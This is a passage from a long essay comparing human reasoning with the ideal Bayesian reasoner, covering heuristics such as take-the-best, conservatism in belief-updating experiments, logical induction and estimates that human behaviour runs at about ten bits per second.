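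Evidence against a belief should multiply its odds by a number below one. A reasoner short of time might multiply by 0.9 instead of the correct 0.5, but saving effort gives her no reason to multiply by 1.2.

Lieder and Griffiths reply that other researchers have already published rational models of belief polarisation. In some of these, people who see contrary evidence conclude that its source is unreliable. Mandelbaum and colleagues had anticipated this answer, and it doesn't seem to work for Batson's believers, who accepted the article. Faith might instead bring people comfort and friends, so that defending it maximises their utility, but this wouldn't show that they reason well about what is true. This explanation would also be another case of choosing people's goals to fit their behaviour.

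Their other example is a weight illusion. People lifted a 250-gram box, then lifted it again in a stack with two 30-gram boxes, and reported that the box alone felt heavier than the stack. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people estimate volume and density separately, adjust each estimate towards what is typical, and multiply the two. They show that such a model can reproduce the illusion. However, the model treats the two lifts as unrelated. Anyone who took into account that the stack included the heavy box would know that the stack couldn't weigh less.

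### When a rough answer is as hard as an exact one

Vul and colleagues assume that the driver in their example can picture each traffic pattern exactly as often as her evidence warrants, and they count only the time this takes. For a large problem, producing even one such sample may be the hard part.

Exact Bayesian inference is NP-hard in general, but many psychologists had assumed that the mind could easily approximate it. In 2011, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij pointed out in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that mathematicians and computer scientists had already proved this assumption false for an important type of problem. The task is to find the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses, given some observations and a network of probabilities. A doctor faces such a task when she asks which combination of diseases a patient has.

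Finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one that is nearly as probable. Even finding any combination whose probability is above some fixed level, such as 1%, is NP-hard.

Programmers find that approximate methods often run quickly and work well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that this happens only on problems that suit those methods. They advise psychologists to specify which problems the mind must solve and then prove that those problems are tractable. For example, even the exact calculation is tractable if the network is close enough to a simple branching tree.

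It is less clear when approximation helps with problems that are too hard to solve exactly. Kwisthout (2015) called this an open question for the task of finding the most probable combination. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, noted that researchers knew much less about what makes approximation tractable than about what makes exact calculation tractable. But according to *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, there are probably distributions from which a computer can draw samples quickly even though it can't calculate their probabilities quickly.

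These proofs are compatible with resource rationality, because the brain still has a best program even if that program approximates Bayes' rule badly. But they undermine the idea that people who make the best use of their brains must come close to the ideal reasoner. A person could reason as well as her brain allows and still waste most of her evidence. Yudkowsky's complaint about wasted evidence and Lieder and Griffiths' account of human thinking could therefore both be right.

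### Better brains and better learning

Russell and Subramanian call bounded optimality a "machine-dependent standard of rationality". A pocket calculator and a supercomputer can both run the best program for their hardware, and the supercomputer will still do far more. Lieder and Griffiths likewise leave open whether evolution should have given us better brains, and suggest studying this by comparing the advantages and drawbacks of different brains.

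In the driver's game, two minds that both make perfect use of their means can score very differently. If each action takes 4 seconds and each sample takes one second, the driver can earn at most 259 points per hour. A mind that draws samples ten times as fast can earn at most 429, by drawing seven per decision.

A mind can also improve by learning more from experience, without thinking any faster. Suppose another driver learns more from the same experience of the city's traffic, so she is 90% sure which route is faster where the first driver was only 80% sure. She still draws one sample per decision and takes a second over it, but she is right 82% of the time and earns 461 points, more than the mind that thinks ten times as fast.

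## The view that the ideal reasoner is the wrong standard

A driver who pictures one traffic pattern instead of five saves time but loses some accuracy. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that people often lose no accuracy by ignoring information. In his view, a simple rule that suits its environment can be more accurate than a method that uses all the information, even when information and time to think are unlimited. He calls this fit ecological rationality, and he rejects the idea that people should be judged by how closely they match an ideal reasoner.

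A heuristic is a simple rule of judgement that ignores some of the available information. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe one that baseball players use to catch a high ball. The fielder fixes his eyes on the ball and runs at whatever speed keeps the angle of his gaze constant. He ends up where the ball comes down, without estimating its speed, its spin or the wind. The rule works only if the ball is already high in the air, so whether it is a good rule depends on the situation.

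### Which city is larger?

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) tested a heuristic called take-the-best on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The task is to say from memory which of two cities has more people. The heuristic relies on cues, which are facts that may indicate a large population. A cue can help only when one city has the feature and the other doesn't. Its validity is how often the city with the feature is the larger one in such pairs.

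| Cue | Validity | Pairs of cities it separates |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | 2% |
| Former exposition site | 91% | 25% |
| Major-league football team | 87% | 30% |
| On the Intercity train line | 78% | 38% |
| State capital | 77% | 30% |
| One-letter licence plate | 75% | 34% |
| University | 71% | 51% |
| In the industrial belt | 56% | 30% |
| Formerly in East Germany | 51% | 27% |

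Someone using take-the-best goes through these steps:

1. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she picks it. If she has heard of neither, she guesses.
2. If she has heard of both, she recalls what she knows about the most valid cue.
3. If she knows that one city has the feature and doesn't know that the other has it, she picks the first city and stops.
4. Otherwise she moves on to the next cue.
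5. If she runs out of cues, she guesses.

Suppose she has heard of both Hamburg and Cologne. As far as she knows, neither is the national capital, and both have been exposition sites, have major-league football teams and are on the Intercity line. But Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne isn't, so she picks Hamburg, which is correct. She never considers the next cue, which would have favoured Cologne because its licence plates begin with a single letter. Under this rule, no number of weaker cues can outweigh a stronger one.

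Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with five methods that use every cue. The simplest, tallying, counts how many of the features each city has. The most elaborate, multiple regression, finds the weights that best fit the cities' actual populations, allowing for overlap between cues. The researchers simulated people who had heard of between none and all of the cities and knew between none and all of the facts about them. Each simulated person judged all 3,403 pairs.

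The essay *Fundamentally Flawed, or Fast and Frugal?* reports that take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time on average, tying for first place with a version of tallying that weights each cue by its validity.

This contest did not separate the methods by much. A variant of take-the-best that tries the cues in random order scored 64.5%, so knowing which cues are best added only 1.3 percentage points. Much of the accuracy came from the first step, which picks a recognised city over an unrecognised one. In a pilot study of 26 Chicago students, the recognised city was larger in about 80% of such comparisons, and the researchers used this figure in the simulation. Someone who has heard of half the cities but knows nothing else about them can use recognition on about half of the pairs and must guess on the rest, which gives 65% correct (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50%). Someone who has heard of every city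 but knows nothing else always has to guess, and gets 50%.

Gigerenzer calls this a less-is-more effect. In the simulation, it depends on the 80% staying the same however many cities a person has heard of. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that the effect also appeared among real students, with Americans doing slightly better on German cities than on American ones, and Germans doing slightly better on American cities.

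The simulated people also started with the correct ranking of the cues, whereas real people have to learn it. In a fairer test, each method learns from some cases and then predicts others. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe such a test on 20 sets of data, including one about which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. On average, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately than regression, and it looked up 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

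Regression is a fairly crude benchmark. In *Fast, frugal, and rational*, Chater, Oaksford and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and other flexible methods on the city task. Take-the-best matched or beat them when the methods learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Gigerenzer and Brighton object that the test included cities the methods had already seen, which favours methods that memorise. When Brighton repeated the test using only new cities, take-the-best beat the other methods at every sample size.

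### How ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a formula from statistics:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise.

If we repeated a study many times with a new sample each time, bias would be how far the average prediction was from the truth, and variance would be how widely the predictions scattered around their average. Noise is the unpredictable part of whatever we are predicting, which no method can remove.

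Suppose we want to estimate a town's average summer temperature. Towns in the region typically differ from the regional average by 2 degrees, and single days typically differ from their town's average by 6 degrees. One method is to use the regional average and ignore the town's own readings. This estimate has no variance, and its squared bias is typically 2² = 4. Another method is to average n days of readings from the town. This estimate has no bias, but its variance is 6²/n if the days vary independently. With four days of readings the variance is 9, so the regional average is the better estimate, but with 36 days the variance falls to 1 and it is better to use the readings.

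Real temperatures show the same pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to random samples of 30 days from London's weather in 2000. More flexible curves fitted those 30 days more closely, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted other days. Curves more flexible than that predicted worse because they also fitted random variation in the sample.

Take-the-best reduces variance by ranking each cue separately and ignoring how the cues are related. Estimating those relationships well takes many cases, and estimates from only a few mostly reflect chance. On the city task, a version of the rule that took the relationships into account did only about as well as the complex methods.

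The simpler version doesn't always predict better. In an artificial environment with unrelated cues, the more elaborate version did, even though take-the-best had no bias there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formula holds only for squared errors. A choice between two cities is either right or wrong, and for such errors bias and variance combine by multiplication. The formula therefore explains why a simple method can predict better, but it doesn't exactly describe the city results.

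### More information with a better prior

Ordinary regression isn't an ideal reasoner, because it starts with no opinion about how much each cue matters. A Bayesian would start with a prior. In the temperature example, she would combine the regional average with the town's readings, and give the readings more weight as they accumulate. With four days of readings she would give them 31% of the weight. Her average squared error is lower than that of either simple method:

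| Days of readings | Regional average only | Readings only | Both, with Bayesian weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a Bayesian never expects to lose by looking at free information before she acts. Let U(a | e) be the value she expects from action a after observing e. Then

Σ P(e) × max U(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × U(a | e),

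where the sums run over the possible observations and each maximum is over her possible actions. On the left she chooses her action after each observation, and on the right she chooses one action in advance. The left side can't be smaller, because after looking she could always take the action she would have taken anyway.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and the biased coin lands heads 80% of the time. Someone who guesses which it is without tossing it will be right half the time. If she tosses it once and says "biased" after a head and "fair" after a tail, she will be right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% of the time.

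The theorem assumes that looking and thinking use no resources, and it calculates the benefit of looking using her own prior. If the biased coin actually lands *tails* 80% of the time, the same toss makes her right only 35% of the time, and she would have done better to guess. Good's theorem is therefore compatible with Gigerenzer's results. Someone with accurate probabilities doesn't expect extra information to harm her, though it can harm someone who interprets it badly.

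In 2018 the psychologists Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love connected heuristics to Bayesian inference by building Bayesian models whose prior could be made weaker or stronger. A model behaved like ordinary regression with the weakest prior, and made the same decisions as tallying or take-the-best with an infinitely strong one. In their simulations the best predictions came from priors in between, which gave some of the information less weight but didn't discard it. The researchers concluded that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of the environment, rather than because they are simple.

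This reply is strong against the claim that ignoring information is good in itself, but weaker against Gigerenzer's advice. The Bayesian in the temperature example had to know that towns differ by about 2 degrees and days by about 6. Someone who doesn't know figures like these has to estimate them, perhaps from the same few cases, and do more calculation, so a crude rule may still be her best choice.

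### Is Bayes a law for every method?

*Against strong bayesianism* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that Bayesian probability theory will explain both the successes and the failures of whatever approximation a person uses. On this view, Bayes' rule is like a law of physics, which applies to an engine whether or not its designer has heard of it. Parpart and her colleagues' work fits this view well, since they explained Gigerenzer's results by finding the priors implicit in his rules.

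Ngo objects that the ideal reasoner isn't really thinking. He imagines a machine made of an enormous table that lists the best action for every possible sequence of observations over the next million years. The machine would behave perfectly without reasoning, so we wouldn't study it to learn how to reason.

Ngo also invents a conversation in which a literal-minded student tries to imitate the ideal. An ideal reasoner has already drawn every conclusion from its old evidence, so she proposes to stop thinking about her own old evidence. It considers every hypothesis, so she wonders how much time to give to evil demons. It gains nothing by making predictions in advance, so she proposes to stop making them. Her teacher rejects each suggestion, which leaves advice such as starting from base rates and changing your mind when the evidence changes. He thinks this advice is good but that it doesn't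 need the ideal to support it.

One of his readers replied with a case from a large company's spelling checker. The reader worked out that the program was multiplying a prior by evidence, and noticed that someone had adjusted the two parts separately to fit the data. He could think of no good reason for that, so he investigated and found that the adjustments seemed to help only because the test data overlapped with the training data. Correcting this improved the program. Knowing Bayes' rule did help him find the fault, though the corrected program still didn't follow the rule exactly.

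*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an essay from August 2025, makes a different objection from frequentist statistics, which judges a method by how often it gives right answers over many uses. Bayesians emphasise coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities obey the laws of probability and change by Bayes' rule, but a coherent person can still be hopelessly wrong. The essay proposes that an ideal reasoner should first of all approach the truth as data accumulate, and be right 95% of the time when it claims to be 95% sure. When there are infinitely many hypotheses, a reasoner who starts with certain coherent priors will fail even to approach the truth.

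In the temperature example, if the differences between towns and between days follow bell curves, the Bayesian's 95% interval after four days of readings extends 3.3 degrees either side of her estimate. Over all the towns in the region, it contains the true value 95% of the time. But for towns 4 degrees warmer than the regional average, it does so only 70% of the time, and for towns 6 degrees warmer, only 17%. A standard frequentist interval contains the true value 95% of the time for every kind of town, but it extends 5.9 degrees either side.

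The narrower interval is better for someone who knows how much towns vary and will visit many of them, but the wider one is safer for someone who doesn't know this or who cares about one unusual town.

Mathematicians have also proved that, under certain conditions, for any method there is a Bayesian method that does at least as well. The essay calls this the Bayesian's best argument but points out that it rules out little. Even if someone always answers "7", no method does better in every case, because her answer is exactly right when the truth is 7. The essay adds that we can find a Bayesian explanation for almost any procedure, however bad.

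If that is so, Yudkowsky's claim is true but not very informative until someone specifies the prior before seeing the results. It becomes informative when the explanation leads to something new, as when Parpart and her colleagues found priors that worked better than the heuristics.

### Standards for people with limits

In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) defends standards that take people's limits into account. He starts from the way we judge actions. Nobody has a duty to lift a five-ton boulder, and walking from Oxford to London can be foolish when there is a train, even for someone able to walk that far. He argues that we should judge thinking the same way, by asking what a person can do and what she would have to give up to do it.

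He therefore wants philosophers to study how people think at least as much as what they end up believing. Someone may use the best method available to her and still arrive at beliefs that contradict one another. We may call those beliefs irrational, but we should add that she could have avoided them only by thinking wastefully.

Another philosopher, Jennifer Carr, doubts that there is a principled line between limits that seem to excuse a mistake, such as a small memory, and those that don't, such as a habit of overrating one's own driving. Thorstad draws the line at cognitive architecture, the parts of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. How much a person can hold in mind at once is part of her architecture. Forgetting her partner's birthday isn't, and neither is choosing an unreliable heuristic when she could have used a better one.

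This sorts Carr's examples well, but one of his reasons for it seems to apply to more than architecture. He says that architecture counts because nobody can change it at the moment of choice. Someone who never learned statistics can't change that at the moment of choice either, though her education isn't part of her architecture.

Thorstad's dispute with defenders of the ideal is narrower than it looks, because he doesn't try to show that the ideal is useless. He leaves open whether ideal and bounded rationality are rival theories or two kinds of assessment, although he leans towards the first. He also thinks Bayesians are better off if they build human limits into their theory, as resource rationality does.

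### Probabilities for unproved mathematics

Several people have tried to extend probability theory to reasoners who are not logically omniscient. In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking responded to Savage's problem about betting on a digit of π. He suggested that we count something as possible for a person until she knows it is false, even if it contradicts other things she knows. She can then give each possible value of the digit a probability of 10% before she calculates it, and a calculation can change her probabilities much as an experiment does.

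Good had a similar idea of probabilities that change through thought alone, which he first called evolving and later dynamic probabilities. A chess player who analyses a position may become more confident that a move wins, even though she has seen nothing new on the board. Both proposals allow sensible people to be unsure about mathematics, but they don't specify which probabilities someone should have before she has finished calculating.

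In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a more definite standard, called logical induction. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price serves as a probability. The traders are computer programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days elapsed. Each day a separate program proves more theorems, and the prices change.

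A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The market meets the standard if no fast trader can exploit it.

Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, for digits too far along to calculate in time. If the digits have no pattern that a fast program can find, a trader who sells these shares every day will gain an average of 10 cents on each, so the market is exploitable. To meet the standard, its prices must approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that the prices in a market that meets the standard also come to satisfy the laws of probability, and come to predict many theorems long before anyone proves them.

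They also described a program that meets the standard, so logical induction, unlike Solomonoff induction, is computable. The program runs through an ever longer list of possible traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which all of them together can't profit. This takes far too much computation to be practical. The standard also allows any finite number of bad prices at the start, with no limit on how long they can continue. Logical induction shows that uncertainty about mathematics can obey strict rules, but a person with ten minutes can't use it to decide what to believe. Ngo suspects that his objections to the Bayesian ideal also apply to logical induction, though he is less confident about this.

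### Calling human minds inefficient

Gigerenzer's evidence is mainly about how well people use their limited computation, and he has to concede that take-the-best doesn't get all the useful information out of the data. When a person stops after two or three cues, the remaining cues may still contain information that a reasoner with a suitable prior could use. His contests show that simple rules often beat regression and neural networks, but those are not the best possible ways to learn from a few cases.

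Those who call people wasteful have to concede that people can't always use the evidence they leave out. Someone who doesn't know how the pieces of evidence are related may become less accurate by trying to use them all.

They also have to say which prior she should have had. Giving four days of readings only 31% of the weight appears to ignore most of the evidence if she should have started with no opinion, but it is exactly right if towns in her region differ by only 2 degrees.

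## How much evidence people waste in experiments

Psychologists can avoid the argument about priors by telling people which prior to use. When the psychologists also choose the possible hypotheses and the strength of each observation, Bayes' rule gives one right answer, and they can measure how far each person's answer is from it.

### Bags of chips

The American psychologist Ward Edwards helped pioneer this research in the 1960s. His best-known example uses two bags of poker chips. One holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other holds 30% red and 70% blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that the experimenter picked the mostly red bag?

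Each red chip multiplies the odds in favor of the mostly red bag by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same number. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The four remaining red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴ = 29.6 to 1, or a probability of 97%. Most people guess about 70% or 80%.

The 12 chips provide log2(29.6) = 4.9 bits of evidence. Someone who says 75% has moved from even odds to 3 to 1, so she has used 1.6 bits, or about a third of them. Someone who says 70% has moved only to 7 to 3, the odds that a single red chip would justify.

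Edwards called this habit conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), he estimated that it takes people "two to five observations to do one observation's worth of work", which means they use 20% to 50% of the evidence. People who guess 70% in the chip example use 25% of the evidence, and those who guess 80% use 41%, both within his range.

Researchers have since run dozens of similar experiments. Economists often summarise them with a formula that David Grether introduced in 1980:

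final odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Someone who follows Bayes' rule has c = 1 and d = 1, while someone with c = 0.5 uses half of the bits in the new evidence. Pooling the published results gives these averages:

| What people saw | Average c | Observations needed to do the work of one |
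|---|---|---|
| Several draws at once, all experiments | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Several draws at once, paid for accuracy | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Draws one at a time, with a new answer after each | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| A single draw, all experiments | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| A single draw, paid for accuracy | 0.86 | 1.2 |

Edwards's estimate is still a good description of how people use several draws at once. But it overstates how much they waste when they see a single draw, which they use nearly in full if they have a reason to try. People also vary widely around these averages. In several experiments that showed the draws one at a time, between a third and a half of the participants didn't change their answer after a new draw.

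### Larger samples, larger losses

In 1972 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two decks of cards to their participants. Two-thirds of the cards in one deck carried an X and the rest carried an O, and in the other deck the proportions were reversed. Each group of participants then considered a different sample:

| Cards drawn | Correct probability of the first deck | Median answer | Share of the evidence used |
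|---|---|---|---|
| 4 X, 2 O | 80% | 68% | 54% |
| 8 X, 4 O | 94% | 70% | 31% |
| 40 X, 20 O | 99.9999% | 70% | 6% |

The answers hardly changed because people judged by the proportion of X cards, which was two-thirds in every sample. Under Bayes' rule, only the difference between the number of X cards and the number of other cards matters, and it grew from 2 to 4 to 20. Two X cards out of two and 51 out of 100 are therefore equally strong evidence, although the first sample feels much more convincing.

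Most experiments find a milder version of this. In the pooled results, doubling a sample while keeping its proportions the same doubles the evidence but increases the bits people use by only about a third. Nine papers that varied the size of samples shown all at once found larger losses with larger samples. *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task* (Phillips and Edwards, 1966) found that conservatism stayed constant as the data increased, so the pattern may depend on how people receive the data.

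One explanation is that people misjudge how likely different samples are. Kahneman and Tversky asked how often boys would make up various percentages of the babies born in a region on one day. Separate groups answered for 10, 100 and 1,000 births a day, and all three gave the same distribution. In fact, at least 70% of the babies will be boys on about one day in six if there are ten births, and practically never if there are a thousand. Someone who doesn't know this has no reason to treat 40 X cards out of 60 as stronger evidence than 4 out of 6. She could apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still get the wrong answer because she would be using the wrong likelihoods.

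Edwards thought people go wrong mainly when they combine several observations. The figures for single draws support him, since most of the loss appears only when people have more than one draw to combine.

Some of the loss may arise when people report their beliefs, not when they form them. If people dislike stating probabilities close to 0% or 100%, they will look conservative whenever the evidence is strong, whatever they privately think. In a 1975 experiment, Michael Donnell and Wesley DuCharme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems. The participants' conservatism disappeared, mostly within the first ten problems. But they then gave answers that were too extreme on a kind of problem that untrained people get about right. They had apparently learned to state more extreme probabilities without learning how to weigh evidence. Longer training may do more. In 1969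 Strub tested undergraduates who had spent 114 hours on lectures, demonstrations and exercises about probability, and their answers were much closer to Bayes' rule than those of beginners.

### Reacting too much

People also make what looks like the opposite mistake, jumping to conclusions from a single striking fact and neglecting base rates (how common something was to begin with). In Grether's formula, base-rate neglect appears as a d below 1. The pooled average of d is 0.60 when people see the draws all at once and 0.88 when they see them one at a time.

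In the cancer screening example, the prior odds are 1 to 99 and a positive test multiplies them by eight, which gives a 7.5% probability of cancer. Suppose someone uses 70% of the bits in the test and 60% of the bits in the base rate. She counts 2.1 of the 3 bits in favour of cancer and 4.0 of the 6.6 bits against it, so her estimate is 21%, nearly three times the right answer. She gave the test too little weight, although she may seem to have overreacted to it, and her estimate is too high because she wasted even more of the evidence in the base rate. People can therefore be conservative and neglect base rates at the same time, and the pooled results show both.

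People can also give new evidence too much weight, especially when it is weak. In an experiment that Dale Griffin and Tversky published in 1992, participants saw a sample of 12 observations and judged how likely it was that the first of two hypotheses was true. Under that hypothesis, each observation had a 60% chance of coming out one way, and ten of the 12 came out that way. When the chance under the rival hypothesis was 25%, the evidence was worth nearly 11 bits, but the median answer of 90% used only 3.2 bits. When the chance under the rival was 50%, the evidence was worth only 2 bits, and the median answer of 85% used 2.5 bits.

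Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, argue that this is a general rule. In their model, people know which way the evidence points but not exactly how much it should change their beliefs. They tested the rule in abstract experiments, a more natural experiment, sports betting markets and financial markets, and found over-inference from weak signals in each. Without the market evidence, a skeptic might attribute the whole effect to bored students answering hypothetical questions.

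If people are unsure how strong a piece of evidence is, it may be sensible to treat it as closer to typical strength, much as the Bayesian estimating a town's temperature pulls four days of readings towards the regional average. In the bag experiments, however, people know the proportions and could calculate the exact strength, so their uncertainty comes from not doing the calculation.

The same people can make both mistakes with the same information. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants underreacted when they inferred the underlying state of affairs and overreacted when they forecast what would happen next. For example, if a firm reported good profits, an investor who followed this pattern would be too slow to conclude that the firm is well run, but too quick to predict high profits next year. This is hard to explain if people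 simply fail to take in part of the evidence, since they should then underreact in both tasks. At least some of the error must arise when people use the evidence they have taken in to form an answer.

The bag experiments may also be unrepresentative because they are so simple. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) model limited attention and imprecise processing, and their model predicts overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy. The bag experiments have only two bags and two colours, which may be why they nearly always find underreaction.

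### Seeing, inferring and choosing

People could answer wrongly because they misperceive the evidence, weigh it or add it up badly, or choose carelessly at the end. In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) designed three experiments with 63 participants to separate these causes.

Participants watched a series of 2 to 16 striped patterns, about three per second. Each pattern was a "card" from one of two decks. Cards in one deck tended to tilt 45 degrees one way and cards in the other 45 degrees the other way, but both decks varied so much that even a card at exactly 45 degrees multiplied the odds of one deck over the other by only 2.7. After the last card, participants said which deck the series had come from. They were more accurate after longer series, but always less accurate than an ideal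 reasoner would have been with the same cards.

The researchers found that the variability of people's choices grew almost in proportion to the number of cards. Carelessness in the final choice should add the same amount of variability however many cards there are, so most of the variability must have come from handling the individual cards.

Poor eyesight would also add error with every card, but it could explain the results alone only if participants confused tilts that differed by about 20 degrees. In the second experiment, a tone sometimes played with the last card to signal that participants should judge only that card. In those cases, they could reliably detect a tilt of about 2.4 degrees.

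When the researchers fitted all three causes together, they attributed 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second to inference. They calculated that errors in inference alone would lead people to choose the deck that the evidence didn't favour in 13% of cases in the first experiment, compared with 2% for errors in seeing alone and 3% for errors in choosing alone.

Inference can go wrong consistently or at random. *Noise in Cognition* points out that someone who calculated precisely but used the wrong method could be just as inefficient as someone who calculated noisily. To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers showed participants in the third experiment each series twice, some time apart, without telling them it was repeated. A wrong method would produce the same mistake both times, but participants often changed their answers. The researchers concluded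 that consistent biases caused about a third of the error and random variation about two-thirds. The biases included giving too much weight to the latest cards and to cards that were nearly vertical or horizontal.

People lost about 30% of the information in each card to the random part alone, and about 40% with the biases included. Drugowitsch and colleagues argue that this is close to the best precision the brain can manage. They had allowed for occasional lapses of attention, and accuracy neither rose with practice nor fell with fatigue. But their conclusion seems premature, because participants attended only two sessions of about an hour, and the researchers acknowledge that days or weeks of practice might help.

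These results don't settle whether people reason by Bayes' rule or by heuristics. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* points out that people can carry out either kind of strategy imprecisely. The random errors measure how precisely people carried out their strategy, and are compatible with several views of what it was, including the idea that people draw only a few mental samples.

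### Where people do well

Vision researchers often compare people with an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the data. They can measure a person's efficiency, the share of the person's observations that the ideal observer would need to do equally well. If the ideal observer needs six cards to match what a person achieves with ten, the person's efficiency is 60%, roughly the figure for the tilted patterns. Edwards's "two to five observations" corresponds to an efficiency of 20% to 50%.

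People do better than that on many visual tasks. In the experiments with tilted patterns, errors in seeing accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variability in people's choices, so vision provided nearly all the information the task required. Still, many claims that human perception is optimal are weaker than they sound. According to *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, most earlier studies compared a perfect Bayesian strategy with heuristics and didn't test an imperfect Bayesian one. In such a comparison, the Bayesian strategy can fit people's choices better than the heuristics do even if people carry it out badly.

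The best-known evidence that people perform well outside perception comes from Griffiths and Tenenbaum's 2006 experiments on everyday predictions. The median guesses were close to a Bayesian's, even though different quantities call for quite different methods. Suppose that a film has taken $10 million so far and you have to guess its final total. Film takings vary enormously, so the best guess is a multiple of what the film has already taken. If the prior probability of a total T is proportional to 1/T², and you are equally likely to hear about the film at any stage of its takings, the median final total is √2 × $10 million, or about $14 million. Life spans cluster around a typical age, so the best guess of a man's life span is nearly the same whether he is 18 or 39. People's guesses roughly followed the right pattern in both cases. They did worse on the reigns of pharaohs, whose length they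 overestimated.

These tasks suit people because people have had years to learn what films and lives are like and have only one new observation to interpret. The experiments therefore test whether people's priors are accurate, but not how well people combine many observations, the step where most of the loss occurs in the bag experiments.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, while behaviour uses about ten. If the rest were wasted evidence, people would be losing 99.999999% of what their senses gather.

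These are bits of data rather than bits of evidence for a hypothesis. A rate of ten bits per second means that a person picks one of about a thousand (2^10) equally probable actions each second. A good typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so she works at about ten bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that how hard she strikes the keys and how often she blinks don't count because they don't affect the text.

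To exclude slow fingers as the cause, Zheng and Meister looked at people who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder inspected it for 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. Other activities give similar rates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
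| Listening to English | 13 |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The estimate for the senses comes mainly from the eye. Each colour-sensitive cell can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the eye's six million can together transmit about 1.6 billion. This capacity is an upper limit on the information they send to the brain about an ordinary scene. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million bits per second, because the retina has already compressed the image.

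Ten is a round number, as the table shows. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the brain-implant company Paradromics puts the limit below 50 bits per second. His company has a commercial interest in faster connections to the brain, but his figure agrees with the upper end of Zheng and Meister's table. Even a fivefold correction would hardly affect a ratio of a hundred million.

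A more serious objection is that the estimate counts only information that affects the task. A typist's brain must also use a good deal of information to keep her balanced on her chair, and she may learn from sights she never notices. Zheng and Meister reply to the second point with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges whose orientations spanned about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their brains adapted. Even if they learned the new range perfectly, they learned only log2(180/40), or about two bits.

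This shows that one general fact about a scene can take very few bits to store, but other things people learn without noticing may not be so simple. The calculation also leaves out how much evidence the kittens needed. It may take many observations to learn a two-bit fact, just as it takes many tosses to learn whether a coin is biased.

### Why throwing data away need not be waste

An ideal reasoner would also ignore most of what reaches the eye. A high-definition film of a coin toss may contain many millions of bits, but only one of them, heads or tails, helps to show whether the coin is biased. Similarly, with the bags of chips, recording the colours of 12 draws in order takes 12 binary digits, but the order is irrelevant. Someone who remembers only that there were four more red chips than blue ones has kept all 4.9 bits of evidence.

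So the ratio of a hundred million doesn't measure how much evidence the typist wastes. To calculate that, we would need to know what questions she is trying to answer and how much the ignored data could help her answer them. The texture of the paper, for example, is almost no help in deciding which key to press next.

Ignoring data becomes a problem when the question changes later. Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene they were just looking at. The guests will have missed most of it, which does them no harm unless they need those details later, for example to help solve a theft. Scientists, like detectives, often don't know in advance which details will matter.

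Still, how fast people take in data probably doesn't limit science. One grid of the alien message in Yudkowsky's story contains 4.2 million digits. At ten bits per second, a person who never slept could take it in within five days, but the scientists in the story took years to understand it.

### From chips to science

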